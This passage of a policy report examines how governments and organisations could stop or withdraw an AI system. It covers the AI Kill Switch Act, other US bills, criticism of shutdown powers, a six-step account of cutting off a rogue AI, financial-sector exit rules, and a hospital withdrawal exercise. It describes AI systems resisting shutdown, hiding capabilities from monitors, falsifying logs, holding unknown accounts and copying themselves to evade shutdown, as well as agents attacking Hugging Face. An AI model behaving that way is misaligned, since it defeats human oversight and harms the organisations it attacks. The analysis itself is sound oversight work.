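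None of the 40 instruments fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. Rules for resuming affect how long users expect to manage without the system. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in stages after training a new classifier, but no law had set the conditions for its return in advance. Unless a hospital knows what the vendor must fix and who will check it, it has to plan for an indefinite withdrawal instead of a two-week one, and that raises C, the expected cost of correction.

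### A power to order a shutdown

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would cover AI systems that were developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices, that a company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. It would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

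A company covered by the bill would have to keep the ability to stop its model from answering requests, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the model down. It would have 15 days to report any "covered incident". The Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to act after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
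- The system did something its developer or operator had not intended, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million of damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- People lost control of the system, for example because it pursued a goal nobody had intended.

The first trigger, as worded, would cover an executive who blocked a shutdown as well as an AI that did so. It is the only one of the four that clearly covers people who defend a system from shutdown. A system that caused damage slowly while working exactly as its developer intended would probably set off none of them.

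An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but that request would not suspend the order. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

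Fines under the bill would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day, so a company of that size might lose more by obeying an order to shut down completely than by paying the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill addresses dependence in its instructions to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write the detailed rules. The agency would have to consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing a model down or disabling one of its capabilities to suspending it or shutting it down. These measures include moving operations that rely on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The agency would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But it could consider these measures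 without requiring them, and the final rules could leave hospitals to find their own backup.

The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 suspension, but neither matches its terms well. The bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the attack began in a structured test involving an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In the Fable 5 case, researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, which does not obviously fall under any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

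In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Congress had December left to pass it, in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu joins the Democratic leadership in the House that month and could reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on advanced AI, but considers their scope and timing uncertain because the Republicans still hold the White House.

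### Other American bills

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but the company, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, which required every senator's consent, and Rand Paul objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

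Kennedy's bill would secure the technical means of stopping a model but leave the authority to do so with the company that earns money from it. Lieu and Moran's bill would secure the technical means and also give the government authority to stop a model, but only after an incident. The Frontier Act, another bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could then act before anyone died, but would have to justify the decision with a prediction rather than something that had already happened.

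Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The bills do specify these things, but they differ on who decides and when.

### Misuse, false alarms and disruption

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials would abuse a shutdown power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls any government kill switch for information technology extraordinarily dangerous. Congress considered a similar power over the internet in 2010 and dropped it, partly because of fears for free speech. Judge Lin's finding that the government had unlawfully blacklisted Anthropic lends some support to his fear.

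Anadolu Agency explains that the company would carry out any order itself. The government would have no switch of its own, so officials could not secretly turn a model off. The Secretary would also have to report each order to Congress. But the same Secretary would rule on the company's first appeal, and an appeal unanswered after five days would count as refused. A company that had done nothing wrong could therefore lose customers before a court heard its case.

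False alarms could do damage even if officials acted honestly. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that an abrupt shutdown could disrupt business and cause economic harm if the government acted too readily. Senator Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

The sponsors emphasised graduated measures when they introduced the bill, which partly answers this. If only one alarm in ten is genuine and a full shutdown costs the economy $2 billion, stopping each real danger costs $20 billion. If slowing the model down contains the danger just as well and costs $200 million each time, that cost falls to $2 billion. The saving disappears if a slower model can still do the harm.

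Thierer also expects that companies will meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, and that the law will not apply to Chinese developers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that customers will prefer agents that can be shut down. Neither offers evidence about AI. In a survey by Kiteworks, which sells security software, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an AI agent in real time. If that is typical, customers' preferences have not yet made such controls standard.

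### Why cutting the power is difficult

If a company refused to stop its model, or couldn't, the government might try to cut off its electricity. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report published in October, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly and legally. They treat cutting off the electricity as the last of six steps.

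| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
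| Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed route is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a medium-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm false logs. The model's developer can't shut down the adapted agent because it has no operational control over it. If no company acts voluntarily, the realistic way to have the agent shut down is through the courts.

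The report covers only American authority over identifiable sites. That authority would not stop an agent that could copy itself elsewhere before officials could issue an order. In an obvious national emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles, so Colgan and colleagues concentrate on a moderately dangerous system. Such systems may run in many places, because using a model takes far less computing power than training it.

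Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. The generators that made a planned withdrawal easier in the five-system example would therefore also keep a dangerous system running after its grid power was cut. In a shared building, every other customer's computers would also stop once the fuel ran out.

Perez proposes reforms that would address some of these gaps. Anyone who controls a site where an agent could be halted would have to remain able to halt it, and the government would gain emergency authority over infrastructure such as data centres. Regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop an agent. Because any stop can fail, he also proposes safeguards for the aftermath, including fallbacks that do not use AI, and these would do the most to address dependence.

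### Exit plans in banking and cloud computing

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and payment firms to have an exit strategy in case they lose the supplier of a computing service that supports a critical function. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move their data and work away from the supplier, and test the plan adequately. Their contracts must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

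A bank that uses a supplier's AI to detect fraud would normally fall under these rules. DORA does more than the AI Act to keep C low, because it requires the customer to be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its own business. As a last resort, financial supervisors can make firms suspend their use of a critical supplier's service. But a bank can satisfy the exit rules by planning to move from one AI model to another. That plan would fail if both models had the same flaw, or if the danger was too urgent to allow a transition period.

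The EU's Data Act makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Since September 2025, providers have generally had to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice and complete the move within another 30 days. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch.

These rules may also cover AI models that customers use over the internet. They would help customers move stored prompts and records, but customers have no right to take the provider's model. The insurer from the earlier example would still have to spend £160,000 retesting 40 workflows on a different model.

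Banks' resolution plans, often called living wills, cover the failure of the bank itself rather than of a supplier. Regulators and the bank list the functions the public can't do without, such as payments and access to deposits, then work out how to keep them running while the bank's owners and creditors take the losses. The supplier contracts these functions depend on must stay in force if the bank fails.

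AI companies could prepare lists, similar to those in banks' resolution plans, of the hospitals, banks and utilities that rely on each model. A failed bank's new owner can keep its payment system running, but a new owner of a dangerous AI model would still have to switch it off. A resolution plan for AI would therefore need to name a substitute for the model as well as a buyer for the company.

### Withdrawing a model in stages

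Developers can also reduce disruption by restricting a model before they remove it. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed restrictions that developers could combine: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, disabling some capabilities, forbidding certain uses or shutting the model down completely. Developers would agree these measures with customers and define fallbacks for them before anything went wrong.

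In one of their scenarios, a company raises the number of requests users may make each hour. The change makes autonomous agents practical, and people use them for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services and energy companies. Staff contact other safety-critical users to discuss moving them to different systems. The restriction lasts several months.

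Exempting the emergency services works because the danger comes from malicious users. Like the Pentagon's long phase-out of Claude, the exemption would be risky if the model itself were dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues also note that developers largely can't enforce these restrictions on models that anyone can download.

### What happened when people used their plans

Estonia's withdrawal of its digital identity cards in 2017 is an example of a staged stop. Researchers had found a flaw that could let an attacker work out a card's secret key. The flaw affected about 760,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. Residents used the cards to sign contracts and access public services online. The government learned of the flaw at the end of August. It kept the cards working while engineers prepared an update, then suspended the affected certificates on the night of 3 November.

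Estonia let doctors and others who needed the card for work get the update first. Other people could use an unaffected phone-based system if they had signed up for it. The update service was overloaded at first, but public services continued. Estonia had more than two months to prepare, and nobody is known to have exploited the flaw while the cards stayed in use. Estonia might not have been able to wait if the danger had been more urgent.

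Rehearsals helped Netflix, which regularly practised moving its customers out of an entire Amazon cloud region. When a fault in the DynamoDB database disrupted Amazon's Northern Virginia region in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief problem and credited the exercises. This is the company's own account of its success. Netflix also moved customers to the same software in another region, which would not help a hospital whose AI model had a flaw, because the model would have the same flaw wherever it ran.

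Hospitals have more relevant experience because they keep paper procedures for when electronic patient records fail. In 2018, Ethan Larsen and colleagues published a study of 76 American safety reports connected with such failures. In nearly half of the reports, staff had no procedure for the situation or did not follow the one they had. Safety reports rarely describe uneventful failures, so the proportion across all failures may be lower. But the result does show that a written plan is not enough if staff have not practised it.

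Preparing a plan does not guarantee that people will use it, as the cases of two European banks show. After a run on Banco Popular in June 2017, the authorities sold the Spanish bank to Santander overnight for one euro, and its branches opened as usual in the morning. The authorities had mainly prepared a different method, but their powers let them adapt. When Credit Suisse was close to failing in March 2023, the Swiss government set aside the resolution plan and arranged a takeover by UBS with public support.

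The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that the plan would have been legal but the economic damage would have been considerable. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that the Swiss could have carried it out. Officials did not use the plan because they judged that C was too high. An AI withdrawal plan could also go unused if ministers did not think seriously about its cost until the emergency.

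### A one-day withdrawal exercise

The hospital group can estimate its own C by withdrawing its AI for a day. Staff first list every task that relies on AI, including tasks done by suppliers, and what each AI system connects to. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, quoted in ITPro, similarly recommends an inventory of AI models and the business processes that depend on them. For each task, the group then decides how large a backlog it could tolerate before patients were at serious risk. British financial regulators already make banks set limits of this kind, called impact tolerances.

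On a weekday with normal bookings, the group turns off access to the AI for everyone taking part. The systems keep running, but only a small safety team can see their output. If the AI flags a possible brain haemorrhage in a scan that nobody has read, a doctor on that team steps in. Everyone else works without the AI and records how much they finish.

The invented results below use the radiologists from the earlier example, who read 1,000 scans a day with AI and 500 without it.

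| Task | Shortfall in one day | Largest tolerable backlog | Working days until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | 500 scans | 2,000 scans | 4 |
| Ordering drugs | 40 orders | 600 orders | 15 |
| Writing discharge letters | 200 letters | 4,000 letters | 20 |

Scan reading is the worst gap because the group could manage without the AI there for only four working days, the shortest limit of any gap. If the vendor needed ten working days to repair a dangerous fault, the group would have to turn the AI back on before the fault was fixed.

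The group also measures how long it takes to recover. With the AI back and some overtime, the radiologists can read 1,100 scans a day, which is 100 more than arrive. They need five working days to clear the backlog from one day without AI, and would need 20 after four days without it.

To narrow the gap, the group pays an outside company to stand ready to read 300 scans a day and lists 100 routine scans a day that it could safely postpone. These measures cut the daily shortfall from 500 scans to 100, so the group now has 20 days before it reaches the limit for scans. Drug ordering now reaches its limit first, at 15 days, which is long enough for the group to wait for a ten-day repair.

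Suppose this arrangement costs £200,000 a year and lowers the cost of stopping the AI from £30 million to £20 million. If the potential harm is £500 million, the group would then stop the AI once it put the probability of harm above 4%, instead of 6%. The arrangement saves £10 million per withdrawal, so on cost alone it pays for itself if the chance of needing a withdrawal in any year is above 2%.

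A one-day exercise without the AI can miss some kinds of dependence. If the AI made the staff rota four weeks earlier, nobody will miss it for scheduling that day, so the schedulers should also try to make the next rota by hand. By the third week, staff may work more slowly than on the first day because they are tired, or faster because they have had practice. The group could test this by withdrawing the AI from one department for a month. It should repeat the one-day exercise every year, since new tasks will have come to rely on AI.

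### When every hospital loses its AI at once

A test by one organisation can't show what would happen if a regulator withdrew a model that the organisations it relies on also used. During the hospital group's exercise, every other hospital still has its AI. Neighbouring hospitals can take ambulances, the outside company has radiologists to spare, and the group's bank and suppliers work normally.

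Suppose 20 hospital groups each arrange for the same company to read 300 scans a day in an emergency, but the company can read only 1,500 a day in total. Each group passes its own test, but in a national withdrawal they need 6,000 scans read a day, and each group gets 75 instead of 300. Even after postponing 100 scans a day, each group falls 325 short daily and reaches its limit in about six working days, not 20. If the company's radiologists also rely on the withdrawn AI, the limit comes sooner.

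A regulator could find this problem by collecting the groups' fallback contracts and adding up what each supplier has promised. It could follow DORA, which requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services and give it to their supervisors. European authorities use these registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on. A register of AI fallbacks would also need to record whether each fallback uses AI and, if so, which model.

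Joint exercises can uncover problems that contracts don't show. Every two years, the Bank of England brings banks and payment companies together to rehearse their response to a simulated disruption, without switching off their systems. A health ministry could go further by withdrawing AI from every hospital in one region for a day while neighbouring regions stood ready to help. The hospitals would compete for the same temporary staff and outside radiologists, as they would in a national withdrawal, but patients could still be treated elsewhere.
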